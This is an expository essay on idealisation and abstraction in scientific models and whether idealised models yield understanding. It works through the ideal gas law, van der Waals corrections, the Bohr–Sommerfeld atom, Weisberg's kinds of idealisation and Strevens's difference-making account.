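# Idealisation and abstraction in scientific models, and whether idealised models give understanding

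## What idealised models are, and the puzzle they raise

A scientific model is a simplified representation that people use to reason about a real system or phenomenon, called the model's target. The model can be a set of equations, a program or a physical object, and the target can be, for example, a gas, a fish population or a city's housing market. Most models contain assumptions that their users know to be false. Economists model buyers as having complete information, and biologists model populations as infinite. Philosophers of science call such assumptions idealisations. They disagree about how a model that contains idealisations can explain anything, and about whether a person who relies on one really understands the target.

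### The ideal gas

The usual example is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V the volume of its container, n the amount of gas in moles, T the temperature counted from absolute zero, and R a constant with the same value for every gas. Seal some gas in a rigid can, so that n and V stay fixed, and heat it from 300 to 330 kelvin (roughly from 27 to 57 °C). T has gone up by a tenth, so P goes up by a tenth as well.

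Physicists can derive the ideal gas law by treating a gas as a collection of moving particles. Suppose one particle of mass m is bouncing about in a cubic box with sides of length L. Each time it hits the right-hand wall, it bounces back and gives the wall a momentum of 2mv, where v is its speed in the direction of that wall. It then has to cross the box and return before hitting the same wall again, which takes a time of 2L/v. The average force on the wall is the momentum divided by the time, or mv²/L. Dividing by the wall's area, L², gives a pressure of mv²/V, where V is the volume of the box. Adding up the contributions of all the particles, and using the fact that temperature is proportional to their average kinetic energy, gives PV = nRT.

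The ideal gas law rests on two false assumptions. The first is that the particles have no volume. Real molecules do, so each has less than the full volume V to move in. The second is that the particles exert no forces on one another. Real molecules attract and repel each other, so a molecule nearing the wall is pulled back by those behind it and hits more softly. The second assumption is odder than it looks, because it rules out collisions between particles. The molecules of a gas normally share out their energy and reach equilibrium by colliding, and only in equilibrium does the gas have a single temperature and pressure for the law to relate.

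The law still describes most gases closely. It breaks down at low temperatures and at high pressures, as Angela Potochnik points out in *Idealization and Many Aims*, and physicists then use corrected versions such as the van der Waals equation. Potochnik also distinguishes the false assumption from the model that contains it. The assumption that a gas consists of point particles that do not interact is an idealisation, and the ideal gas law is an idealised model. The law is approximately right about many gases, even though no gas consists of point particles. People who confuse the two tend to conclude either that the model must be wrong about pressure because the assumption is false, or that the assumption must be more or less true because the model predicts well.

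### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

Potochnik defines an idealisation as an assumption that scientists make without regard for its truth, often knowing that it is false. Abstraction leaves a feature of the target out of the model without saying anything false about it. For example, PV = nRT omits the colour of the gas's container. Stuart and Kozlov (2025), in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, take the now standard wording from the philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones, for whom idealisation "requires the assertion of a falsehood" and abstraction "involves the omission of a truth". A single model can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of the mechanical model of the planets, in which astronomers track position over time and ignore nearly everything else about a planet (abstraction), while treating each planet as a perfect sphere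 (idealisation).

Approximation is a third thing, and Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, has a neat case for telling it apart from idealisation. A body of unit mass falls through a medium that resists it slightly. Its speed v changes at the rate

dv/dt = g − kv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the friction. If the body starts from rest, its speed at time t is

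v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has just begun, the first term makes up nearly all of the sum, so v = gt is accurate enough. If k is 0.1 per second, v = gt gives 9.8 metres per second after one second, while the correct figure is 9.3. After ten seconds it gives 98 metres per second instead of 62, an error too large for most purposes.

Applying v = gt to a real falling body gives an inexact description of that body, which is an approximation. One can instead imagine a body falling in a vacuum, a fictional system for which v = gt is exactly right. Norton reserves the word "idealisation" for the fictional system itself. On Potochnik's usage, the fall in a vacuum is an idealised model, and the idealisation in it is the assumption that there is no air. One cannot always get from an approximation to a fictional system that fits it. Norton's example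 is a colony of bacteria that grows exponentially. The exponential formula is always slightly off, since bacteria come in whole numbers, and it becomes more accurate as the colony grows. But a colony of infinitely many bacteria is no use as a model of this growth, because the formula would reduce to "infinity equals infinity".

### Leaving friction out, or setting it to zero

Omission and distortion can be hard to tell apart. Suppose two physicists model a puck sliding across an ice rink. One lists the forces on the puck without mentioning friction. The other writes down a term for friction and sets it to zero. Both get the same equation and predict that the puck will slide for ever at a constant speed. By Thomson-Jones's wording, the first physicist seems to have abstracted and the second to have idealised, but one line of algebra seems too small a difference to support that distinction.

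The usual reply is that the first physicist has also got something wrong. A model of a sliding puck includes the total force on it, so leaving out one of the forces makes the total wrong. The model does not represent colour at all, so leaving out the puck's colour falsifies nothing in it. On this view, an omission is an abstraction only if it does not distort anything the model does represent.

This seems right for the puck, but it helps less where causes interact. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, cites the philosopher Collin Rice's objection that leaving out some features almost always distorts others. For example, a model of how an organism develops that omits the environment also misrepresents the contribution of the genes. Sánchez-Dorado's own case is the oceanographer Marie Tharp, who in the 1950s drew the floor of the Atlantic as if the water had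 been drained away. Having left out the water, Tharp had to invent shadows for mountains that no sunlight reaches. Hancox-Li (2017), in *Idealization and Abstraction in Models of Injustice*, makes a related point against the political philosopher Charles Mills, who objected to idealisations in political theory but not to abstractions. Hancox-Li argues that either the difference between them depends on the modeller's purpose, or every model in political theory contains idealisations.

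Anyone who explains the ideal gas law by its derivation cannot, I think, use the distinction to defend the model as merely leaving out the size of molecules. PV = nRT has no term for size, but the derivation treats the whole box as room for the particles to move in, which is correct only if their size is zero.

### Why falsehood is not enough

Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, argues that being false is not enough to make an assumption an idealisation, since errors, lies and many hypotheses are false too. Scientists remove an error because it is false, but they don't remove a frictionless plane for that reason, since they knew about the friction from the start. Physicists put friction back when they want to know something else, such as where the puck will stop. Mäki adds that idealisations involve some kind of perfection, often an extreme value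 such as zero or infinity, so not every convenient distortion counts as one. Potochnik's definition is broader on this point.

Mäki also thinks it is a mistake to read an idealisation as a statement about the world. An economist who sets a country's exports and imports to zero may mean that its trade is too small to matter for the question at hand, that the model applies only to countries with almost no trade, that the assumption makes the mathematics easier, or that a later version will include trade. These claims can be true even though "exports are zero" is false. The ideal gas can be read in the same way. At everyday temperatures and pressures, air molecules take up well under one per cent of the room they are in, so "their volume is negligible" is true for many purposes.

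This removes some of the strangeness, though probably not all of it. A physicist who believes the true claim still calculates with the false one, because "negligible" is not a number that one can put into a derivation.

### Explaining and understanding

Potochnik illustrates the gas law with a can of hairspray left in a car on a hot day. The pressure in the can rises, and philosophers have proposed different requirements for a good explanation of why. For Carl Hempel, whose work set the terms of the modern debate, an explanation shows that the event was to be expected, given a law and the circumstances. Here the law is PV = nRT, and the circumstances are a fixed volume and a rising temperature. Others want the cause, which is that the heat makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often. On James Woodward's account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have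 differed had the conditions been different. If the car had been in the shade, for example, the pressure would have risen less. The three accounts diverge in harder cases, but the gas law, or the molecular picture behind it, satisfies all of them here.

In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) call explanation "the royal road to scientific understanding". But someone can have an explanation without understanding it. A pupil can recite PV = nRT and have no idea what will happen to a sealed can when it is heated. By de Regt's test, scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. Someone who finds the gas law intelligible can see at once that heating a sealed can raises the pressure and that heating a balloon mostly makes it bigger. On this account,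 scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation and is free of contradictions, but the explanation does not have to be true.

The discussion so far has been about understanding why a single phenomenon happened, or why it happens in general. People also speak of understanding a whole subject, such as thermodynamics. Catherine Elgin, the philosopher who has done most to defend a place for falsehoods in understanding, is concerned with this broader kind. According to Potochnik, Elgin holds that to understand a domain is to endorse, on reflection, a network of connected commitments that are in "reflective equilibrium", which roughly means that one has adjusted them to each other until they fit together. Potochnik's own account is about single phenomena and what it takes to grasp some pattern in them.

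An idealisation matters more when explaining a single event than when understanding a whole subject. Someone who understands thermodynamics knows a great many truths about it, so it is easy to accept that the subject also treats gas molecules as point particles, which is false. But that assumption is close to the centre of the explanation of why the pressure in a can went up.

### Three claims that cannot all hold

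The puzzle about idealised models comes from three claims, each of which is hard to give up:

1. Our best scientific explanations contain falsehoods.
2. These explanations give us understanding.
3. An explanation gives understanding only if everything in it is true.

If the first two claims are true, then something containing falsehoods gives understanding, and the third claim is false. The ideal gas and the infinite populations of evolutionary biology are evidence for the first claim. Potochnik stresses in *Abandoning Veritism* that scientists keep using such explanations even when more accurate ones are available, so they are not using them only for want of anything better. Anyone who denies the second claim has to accept that people understand rather little in physics or biology. The third claim is called veritism, or factivism. Its appeal is clearest when an explanation is bad. A doctor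 who attributes a fever to an excess of blood may feel enlightened but does not understand the fever.

Hardly anyone in the debate gives up the second claim. Several philosophers reject the first, by arguing that the falsehoods are not really part of the explanation:

- Michael Strevens holds that an idealisation serves to mark a factor as making no difference to the outcome.
- Insa Lawler and Christopher Pincock hold that idealisations help people to reach an explanation whose own content is true.
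- Mäki suggests that many idealisations are only apparently false, because what the modeller means by them can be true.

The others change the third claim or drop it:

- Kareem Khalifa loosens it, so that an approximately true explanation is enough and the idealisations are scaffolding for limited human minds.
- Potochnik and Elgin drop it, and hold that false assumptions can contribute to understanding because they are false.

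Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, even argues that scientists ought to neglect the features that a good model leaves out, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for, and many of those patterns show up only under idealising assumptions. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, grants that Elgin has drawn attention to things that veritists tend to overlook, but argues that they have plausible replies. The camps are also closer than the three claims suggest. According to Potochnik, nearly everyone now accepts that idealisations are valuable in explaining and that an explanation has to be accurate in some respect, but they disagree about which respect.

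## How models are simplified and how the simplifications are checked

An old answer to the puzzle is that the falsehoods are temporary. Scientists simplify a problem until they can solve it, then put back what they left out, and believe only the corrected result. The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave this view its standard form in 1985. He called the method Galilean idealisation, after Galileo, who worked out how bodies would fall in a vacuum and treated air resistance as a separate influence to allow for later. Philosophers now call putting back what was left out de-idealisation, though the word also covers checking an idealisation against something more realistic without removing it.

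### Adding the complications back

*Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (Bakshi 2022) describes several activities that McMullin counted as Galilean idealisation. In causal idealisation, an experimenter simplifies the situation itself, for example by rolling a hard ball down a smooth groove so that friction hardly matters. A theorist can instead simplify the model, either by leaving out something known to matter (formal idealisation) or by leaving unspecified something that nobody knows about yet (material idealisation). In 1913, for example, physicists could model an atom without knowing what was inside its nucleus.

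Formal idealisations are the easiest to correct. Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, gives the example of a pendulum that swings without friction or air resistance. The model has an equation for the forces on the pendulum, so a physicist can add a term for air resistance, and the model pendulum then slows down and stops, as real ones do.

McMullin thought the success of such corrections was evidence for the original model. If the pendulum model merely happened to fit the data, there would be no reason to expect adding air resistance to improve its predictions. On this argument, the correction works because the model was roughly right about what makes a pendulum swing. In a passage Saatsi quotes, McMullin calls this "a strong argument for a moderate version of scientific realism". Scientific realism is the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, even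 about things nobody can observe. McMullin counted only corrections motivated by the model itself, since almost any model can be made to fit if one is free to add enough terms.

### The Bohr atom

McMullin's main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, in which one electron orbits a nucleus as a planet orbits the Sun. Bohr took the nucleus to be at rest, as if it were infinitely heavy. The electron obeys Newton's mechanics and gives off no light while it stays in its orbit, although by the physics of the time an orbiting charge should. Only certain orbits are possible, and their energies in electronvolts are

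E = −13.6/n², with n = 1, 2, 3, …

The atom emits light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one, and the difference in energy determines the colour. The Rydberg constant sets the scale for all the wavelengths of hydrogen's light, and Bohr used the model to calculate it from the mass and charge of the electron, the speed of light and Planck's constant. The result agreed with the measured value to three figures.

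The first simplification treats the nucleus as motionless. The electron pulls on the nucleus, so a real nucleus moves a little. The correction replaces the electron's mass m in the formula with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron, so the energies shrink by about 0.05 per cent. Even this small change mattered for helium atoms that have lost one of their two electrons. If nuclei never moved, the energies of such an atom would be exactly four times those of hydrogen. But the helium nucleus is about four times as heavy as hydrogen's and moves less, so the factor is 4.0016. According to Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, this correction removed most of the remaining gap between Bohr's predictions for helium and the laboratory measurements.

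The other correction concerns speed. In the lowest orbit the electron travels at about 1/137 of the speed of light, fast enough for relativity to have a small effect. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld published a relativistic version of the model with elliptical as well as circular orbits. A second whole number k, from 1 up to n, gives the shape of the orbit: the ellipse is k/n times as wide as it is long, so k = n is a circle. To a good approximation the energies are

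E = −(13.6/n²) × [1 + (α²/n²)(n/k − 3/4)],

where α is about 1/137. In Bohr's model, orbits with the same n have the same energy whatever their shape. In Sommerfeld's, a narrow ellipse has slightly less energy than a circle. For n = 2 the difference is about 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 40,000 of the energy of the red light that hydrogen emits when its electron drops from n = 3 to n = 2. The red line should therefore be a close pair of lines. Michelson and Morley had found in 1887 that it was.

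When α is set to zero, Sommerfeld's formula reduces to Bohr's. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, take this to justify using Bohr's simpler model, since it shows that Bohr's results did not depend on ignoring relativity. This reduction also shows how large the error is.

Schindler doubts that these steps were de-idealisations at all. Sommerfeld added ellipses to the circles rather than replacing them, and even took the circles to be the most likely orbits. Bohr and Sommerfeld wanted to fit the spectrum, and neither wrote of making the model more realistic. Schindler also finds it odd to appeal to ordinary physics to correct a model whose electron already violates it by not radiating. McMullin counted electron spin, which physicists added in 1925, to the model's credit, but admitted that the original model gave no reason to expect it.

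The point about ellipses seems right, and Luo and Chua note that Bohr had allowed for elliptical orbits from the start. The objections are weakest against the correction for the moving nucleus, because physicists knew that nuclei were not infinitely heavy, and the correction follows from that fact whatever the motive for making it.

A worse problem for McMullin is that electrons do not have orbits. In modern quantum mechanics, the same formula for these energies follows from a wave equation and electron spin, neither of which Sommerfeld had. The historian Helge Kragh, whom Schindler quotes, attributes Sommerfeld's result to "some sort of historical magic". So a model can be corrected very successfully and still be wrong about what the thing is like. McMullin could make the weaker claim that the model must have got something right, such as how the energies depend on n, but the success of the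 correction does not show which part that was.

### Weisberg's three kinds of idealisation

Scientists do not plan to correct every idealisation. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) sorts idealisations by what scientists want from them. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg argue in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind needs its own justification.

**Galilean idealisation** simplifies a problem to make it solvable. The justification is practical and lapses as mathematics and computers improve, because the long-term goal is to represent the system being modelled completely. For example, a chemist who cannot solve the equations for a large molecule exactly will simplify them, but will simplify them less with a faster computer.

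**Minimalist idealisation** keeps only the main causes of a phenomenon. Weisberg's example is the Ising model of a magnet, which represents each atom as an arrow on a grid that points up or down and affects only its neighbours. Real magnets are far more complicated, but if the model already contains the causes that matter, adding the others would complicate it without explaining more. The modeller therefore has no reason to add them, even when it would be easy.

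**Multiple-models idealisation** means building several models of the same target, with assumptions that contradict one another, and not expecting a single best model to replace them. The justification is that scientists' goals for a model can conflict. For example, a population model that applies to every species will not give precise numbers for one lake. Weather forecasters also use several models that simplify the atmosphere differently. However, Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that Weisberg's account misdescribes scientists who run models together as an ensemble.

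Whether an idealisation is Galilean or minimalist seems to depend more on how it is used than on what it assumes. An engineer who starts with the ideal gas law and corrects it for a high-pressure tank is treating "molecules have no volume" as a Galilean idealisation. A teacher who uses the same law to explain why a heated can may burst is treating that assumption as a minimalist one. The engineer needs to check how large the error is, while the teacher needs to check that molecular size isn't what makes the pressure rise.

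### How far to trust the ideal gas law

For the engineer's question there is a standard calculation. The van der Waals equation corrects both false assumptions behind PV = nRT:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT.

The constant b is the room that a mole of molecules takes up, which leaves V − nb free. The constant a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another. The backward pull on a molecule nearing the wall and the number of molecules hitting the wall are both proportional to the gas's density, n/V, so the loss of pressure is proportional to n²/V². Both constants differ from gas to gas. When a and b are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law.

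For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar L²/mol² and b about 0.0427 L/mol. Rearranging the equation gives

P = nRT/(V − nb) − an²/V².

One mole at 300 kelvin then has these pressures:

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Effect of molecular size | Effect of attraction | Van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.9 litres | 1.002 bar | +0.002 bar | −0.006 bar | 0.998 bar | 0.4% lower |
| 0.5 litres | 49.9 bar | +4.7 bar | −14.6 bar | 40.0 bar | 20% lower |

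At 24.9 litres, where the pressure is close to atmospheric, the ideal gas law is good enough for nearly anything, but someone designing a valve could not rely on it at 0.5 litres. Between these volumes, the relative difference is roughly (b − a/RT)/V, or −0.10/V at 300 kelvin with V in litres. Anyone who can accept an error of one per cent can therefore use the ideal gas law for carbon dioxide at this temperature for volumes down to about 10 litres per mole, which corresponds to pressures up to about 2.5 bar.

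That justifies using the law for one gas, at one temperature, over a certain range and to a certain accuracy. It does not show that the two false assumptions are nearly true. The assumptions cause opposite errors in the predicted pressure, and part of the law's accuracy comes from these errors partly cancelling. At 0.5 litres, correcting for attraction alone would lower the predicted pressure by 29 per cent, and correcting for size alone would raise it by 9 per cent. According to the van der Waals equation, the two corrections very nearly cancel at around 1,000 kelvin, provided the gas is not too dense. The ideal gas law is very accurate there, even though the molecules are the same size and attract each other just as strongly as at lower temperatures.

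The van der Waals equation is also an idealised model. Luo and Chua point out that it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres and that its predictions are often noticeably inaccurate. They still consider it more realistic than the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, because it fits measurements better and predicts that a gas can turn into a liquid. Carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin does this under enough pressure, but the ideal gas law doesn't allow for it.

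### Is there anything to go back to?

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that scientists hardly ever build a model by taking things out of a full description of the target, though talk of adding complications *back* suggests that they do. Scientists often start with something simple, such as a hunch about what matters or an equation borrowed from another field, so they have no fuller version to return to. Van der Waals, for instance, had to work out the two terms he added to the gas law, since they were not terms that earlier physicists had removed.

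Knuuttila and Morgan's own cases come from economics. The economist Frank Knight described an ideal economic agent with perfect knowledge and foresight. This agent had no need to reason, and Knight later likened it to a slot machine. Making the agent more realistic takes more than removing some of its foresight, because an agent who doesn't know the future has to reason about it. An economist would have to supply a new theory of human intelligence, because Knight hadn't started with one and then removed it.

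Their longest example is the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that health services use to compare treatments. It began as "utility", the economists' very general term for the value a person gets from something. Turning U in an equation into a number that can help to decide who gets a new hip took work of four kinds, as they describe it:

- *Concretising*: economists had to decide what utility consists of for a patient, for example survival, comfort or freedom from side effects.
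- *Reformulating*: they had to choose a mathematical form, and settled on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) with equal steps, although going from 0.1 to 0.2 may not be worth the same to a patient as going from 0.8 to 0.9.
- *Recomposing*: they had to bring in age, family circumstances and other influences on how people value their health, many of which also influence one another.
- *Situating*: they had to fill the model with survey answers and costs from a particular group of patients in a particular health system, and would have to do so again for another.

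Most of this is invention. The equal steps are a new idealisation, introduced while making the model more usable, so it is hard to say whether the final measure is less idealised than the original U. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that there is no precise way to talk about degrees of idealisation.

This is a good argument against treating reversal as the normal case, but it does not show that reversal never happens. In one economic model, two firms sell the same product, can each supply the whole market, and undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making the product. If we change only the assumption about supply, so that neither firm can serve every customer, the price no longer has to fall that far. This is much like adding b to the gas law. But Cassini notes in *Deidealization* that a corrected model is usually more complex and sometimes impossible to solve, so philosophers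 who judge models by their purpose may count the correction as a loss.

### Checking without a full description

Luo and Chua agree that nobody has a full description of anything. They say that if de-idealising a model meant recovering a full description, Bohr's model would have had no justification in the 1920s, when nobody knew what a proton was made of. Potochnik holds that idealisations therefore go unchecked, but Luo and Chua disagree. They think it is enough to show that a model is close to something more realistic, which may itself be idealised. How close it has to be depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but not for studying facial expressions. Luo and Chua describe three ways of showing closeness, none of which requires returning to a full description.

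Some idealised models belong to a family with more realistic ones, differing only in the values of certain constants. The ideal gas law and the van der Waals equation differ only in a and b, and Bohr's and Sommerfeld's formulas only in α. In such a family, physicists can prove that the realistic models' predictions approach those of the idealised model as the constant goes to its limit, and can calculate the error along the way. This is the best check they have, but it is often unavailable. Collin Rice argues that some distortions cannot be separated and corrected one by one, and philosophers dispute whether models that assume infinitely many molecules can be checked this way. Sometimes a quantity does not approach the expected limit. Empty space with a small cosmological constant (a built-in tendency to expand) should become more and more like flat space as the constant shrinks to zero,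 but its energy does not approach the flat-space value. The philosopher Roberto Torretti raised a further difficulty for cosmology, which is that correcting a model of the whole universe would seem to require the details of everything in it. Weatherall (2025), in *Spacetime Models for Cosmology*, replies that cosmologists have made partial corrections and learned from them.

The first models of black holes were exact solutions of Einstein's equations, which physicists could find only by assuming perfect symmetry, for example that the black hole is a perfect sphere. The solutions contained a singularity, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists long suspected that the assumed symmetry had produced the singularity. Matter falling inwards from all sides with perfect symmetry all arrives at one point, but real matter might miss it. The solutions had no constant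 that represented the amount of symmetry, so nobody could settle the question by adjusting one.

In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking approached the question using different mathematics. Without solving the equations or assuming any symmetry, they proved that under quite general conditions some paths through space and time must end. One of the conditions was the existence of a trapped surface, a region's boundary from which even light can only move inwards. At first there was no evidence that such surfaces could form in nature, but in 2009 Demetrios Christodoulou proved that they can form from fairly general starting conditions. So three families of models, with different simplifications, all contain singularities.

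However, "singularity" means a place of infinite curvature in the symmetrical models and a path that ends in the theorems. Luo and Chua admit that the two need not go together, but find them similar enough to speak of "conceptual continuity". The theorems show that the breakdown is not a product of the assumed symmetry, but they give less support to the claim that the curvature becomes infinite.

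Luo and Chua extend this check to models of different phenomena. Physicists can define the energy of gravitational waves cleanly only by assuming that space is exactly flat infinitely far away. Radio waves raise a similar problem, and for them it is enough to be far from the transmitter. Since gravitational waves weaken with distance in the same way, the idealisation is probably harmless for them too. This argument from analogy is weaker than the original check because it depends on how alike the two kinds of wave are.

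When no better model is available, scientists can compare a model's predictions with data. According to Luo and Chua, one good prediction shows little, and the test is whether the gap between prediction and measurement keeps shrinking as scientists refine the model. Calculations from Newton's theory of gravity at first gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit slowly turns, and some astronomers began to doubt the theory. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further, including terms that others had dropped as too small, and the gap closed, which showed that the fault had been in the simplified calculation.

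By contrast, each refinement of the Bohr–Sommerfeld model improved its predictions for hydrogen, but in other cases the predictions still disagreed with measurements whatever physicists tried. Many had given up on the model before Schrödinger's theory replaced it. Physicists still use it as a first approximation for hydrogen, where they know how large its errors are.

Luo and Chua's evidence is less impressive for the Ising model. In the 1960s physicists used it to predict a number that describes how a fluid's pressure varies with its volume near the critical point, where liquid and gas become indistinguishable. The Ising model gave 5.2, older theories gave 3, and the measured value was about 4.2, so the Ising model was only slightly closer. The case for it rests mainly on later work, when better calculations and experiments brought the predicted and measured values closer together.

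McMullin would not have been satisfied with agreement alone. He distrusted quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, in which physicists removed infinite quantities from their calculations by a procedure they could not justify. Luo and Chua answer that the theory later predicted new effects correctly, and that physicists found a justification for the procedure only in the 1970s. Their point that physicists had good reason to rely on the theory before then seems right about its predictions. However, Sommerfeld's formula also agreed with the measurements, and the orbits it was derived from do not exist, so agreement of this kind is much weaker evidence for a model's description of the world than for its predictions.

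A model that passes one of these checks need not be replaced by the more realistic one. Luo and Chua say that scientists may keep the idealised model because it is easier to use, or even because it explains more. The second reason needs more explanation, because all three checks measure how close a model comes to something more accurate, and closeness cannot make the less accurate model the better explanation.

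## Idealisation as a way to mark what makes no difference

Michael Strevens has proposed how the less accurate of two models could explain more. He holds that a good explanation contains only the factors that made a difference to whether something happened, and that a modeller can use a false assumption to tell readers that another factor made no difference. He set out this account in his book *Depth* (2008) and extended it in *How Idealizations Provide Understanding* (2017).

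### Finding the difference-makers

The procedure starts with a true causal account that guarantees the outcome. Weatherson gives an example in *Explanation, Idealisation and the Goldilocks Problem*. Sam bought a carton of raw eggs at midday, ate them all and is now vomiting. This can be written as an argument with the premises that Sam bought the eggs at midday and ate them, that eating so many raw eggs makes people vomit, and that nothing intervened. The conclusion is that Sam vomits. Strevens requires the premises to be true and each step of the argument to follow a step in the real causal process.

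The next step is to remove or loosen premises as long as the conclusion still follows. The time of purchase can go, because the eggs would have had the same effect whenever Sam bought them. The premise that Sam ate them has to stay, which makes eating the eggs a difference-maker. An exact number can be loosened to a range. If Suzy breaks a window by throwing a brick at 17 miles an hour, saying that she threw it at between 5 and 30 miles an hour is enough to explain the break.

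On its own, this rule would favour some worse explanations. If a bottle of vodka would also have made Sam vomit, then "Sam ate the eggs or drank the vodka" is a weaker claim than "Sam ate the eggs" and still guarantees the outcome, but it is a worse explanation. Strevens therefore also requires cohesion, meaning that the causal processes a premise allows for must shade into one another. Slow throws shade into fast ones through all the speeds in between, but there are no such intermediate cases between poisoning by eggs and poisoning by vodka.

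This leaves the least detailed causal story that still makes the outcome certain or very likely. In a short summary of his book *Depth*, Strevens (2011) distinguishes details that affect how something happens from those that affect whether it happens. The exact speed of the brick affects where the glass lands, but not whether the window breaks.

### Boyle's law without collisions

Strevens's main example is Boyle's law, the special case of the ideal gas law in which temperature is fixed and PV stays roughly constant for a given amount of gas. A full causal account of the gas in a container would follow every molecule, each of which collides with others several billion times a second in ordinary air, but the usual derivation assumes that molecules never collide with each other.

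We can leave out collisions between molecules because they hardly change the average force on the walls. When two identical molecules meet head-on, they swap velocities, so each delivers the push that the other would have delivered. Molecules that collide at an angle don't simply swap velocities, but their total momentum and energy stay the same, and in equilibrium collisions speed up molecules as often as they slow them down. A small effect remains because molecules take up space.

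According to the van der Waals equation, doubling the volume of a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin raises PV by only 0.2 per cent if the gas starts at 24.9 litres, but by 12 per cent if it starts at 0.5 litres. The forces between molecules are the reason PV is not roughly constant in the dense gas, but they make no difference to whether it is roughly constant in the thin gas.

Whether a factor makes a difference also depends on the question. In *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*, Strevens describes the phenomenon as a relationship in a dilute gas "at equilibrium". To explain how fast a gas returns to equilibrium after a piston moves, a physicist has to include collisions.

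### Why assume something false?

An explanation that omits collisions contains all the difference-makers and nothing false. Physicists who go further and assume that molecules never collide add no cause to the explanation. According to Strevens, they are telling readers that collisions make no difference.

Leaving a factor out of a model is a poor way to tell readers that it makes no difference. If a model doesn't mention collisions, a reader could conclude that they are irrelevant, that the physicist forgot them, or that nobody has worked out their effect. If the physicist explicitly assumes that there are no collisions, which everyone knows is false, and still derives the right law, the reader has a better reason to think collisions are unimportant. Such an assumption is most useful when readers would have expected the factor to matter.

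Weatherson takes "zero" in such a model to mean "somewhere in a range that includes zero", with the width of the range depending on the question. Suppose four petrol stations on the same corner nearly always charge the same price. An economist explains this by assuming that drivers spend zero effort finding out all four prices, so a station charging more than the others would lose all its customers. Looking at prices takes drivers some effort, which is why the stations put up such big signs. That effort is small enough to treat as zero when explaining why the prices match, but the economist has to count it when explaining the signs.

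In the 2017 paper, Strevens says that marking the factors that make no difference is only a first step. Scientists can also learn *why* a factor makes no difference by changing an idealised model and seeing what happens, for example by putting collisions back into the gas.

Readers need separate evidence that a factor set to zero makes no difference, because a physicist may also set it to zero just to make a problem solvable. For gases, this evidence comes from more accurate equations, in which the terms for the forces between molecules shrink as the gas gets thinner. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue from this that marking a factor as irrelevant is only a convenience.

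### Genes and ducks

Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober defend a similar view of biological models in *Cartwright on Explanation and Idealization* (2002). They discuss optimality models, in which biologists work out which trait would serve an organism best and expect natural selection to have favoured it. These models describe selection and ignore other influences on evolution. Elgin and Sober call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would not change the predicted value much, and hold that a model whose idealisations are harmless can explain.

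Their test and Strevens's can give different answers. One of Strevens's examples is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. People with two copies have the disease, but people with one copy resist malaria. Suppose that, for every child of a person with one copy, people with no copies have 1 − s children on average and people with two copies have 1 − t. Selection alone then brings the gene's frequency to

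q = s/(s + t).

If s is 0.15 and t is 1, the gene's frequency settles at about 13 per cent. The model excludes mutation by setting its probability to zero. It excludes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which genes are passed on, by treating the population as infinite.

In a real population of N people, drift typically changes the frequency by about √(q(1 − q)/2N) in a generation, which is 0.02 percentage points for a million people and 1.7 for a village of 200. Suppose drift has lowered the village's frequency to 9 per cent. Elgin and Sober would have to count drift as important there, because including it changes the predicted frequency a good deal. Strevens can still leave it out when explaining why the gene has not died out. Strevens's test seems better for that question, but anyone who wants to know the frequency in the village needs Elgin and Sober's.

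Both tests assume the model is right about the causes that matter. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, argues that optimality models are often wrong about them, and discusses a model of eiders, sea ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. The birds benefit most from diving in the middle of their foraging period, when the current is slack, but they often dive most at the beginning and the end.

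Heath and colleagues explained this in 2010 with a model that divides a tidal cycle of 372 minutes into one-minute steps. At each step a duck can dive, rest on the water or climb out on to the ice. The model tracks the energy each choice uses or gains, the food in the duck's stomach and its energy reserves. The researchers calculated which choices would yield the most energy over the whole cycle. The result matched the behaviour of real eiders better than did simpler models that considered only the time available or only the net energy gained from diving.

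Like other optimality models, this one idealises evolution by assuming an infinite population, asexual reproduction, offspring exactly like their parents and unchanging selection. It also assumes that selection favours only energy intake. Rice objects that these assumptions misrepresent selection itself, the supposed difference-maker, as well as drift and other side issues.

Strevens's best reply is to ask which facts about selection make the difference. His procedure removes irrelevant details and also makes the difference-makers less specific. Made general enough, the premise about selection is only that, over many generations, eiders that gained more energy tended to leave more young, and that the young tended to resemble their parents. If this is enough to make the observed pattern of diving likely, the model is right about the difference-maker and wrong only about details that don't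 matter. Strevens treats equilibrium explanations the same way. If a population would reach the same state from any starting point, the path it took makes no difference and does not belong in the explanation.

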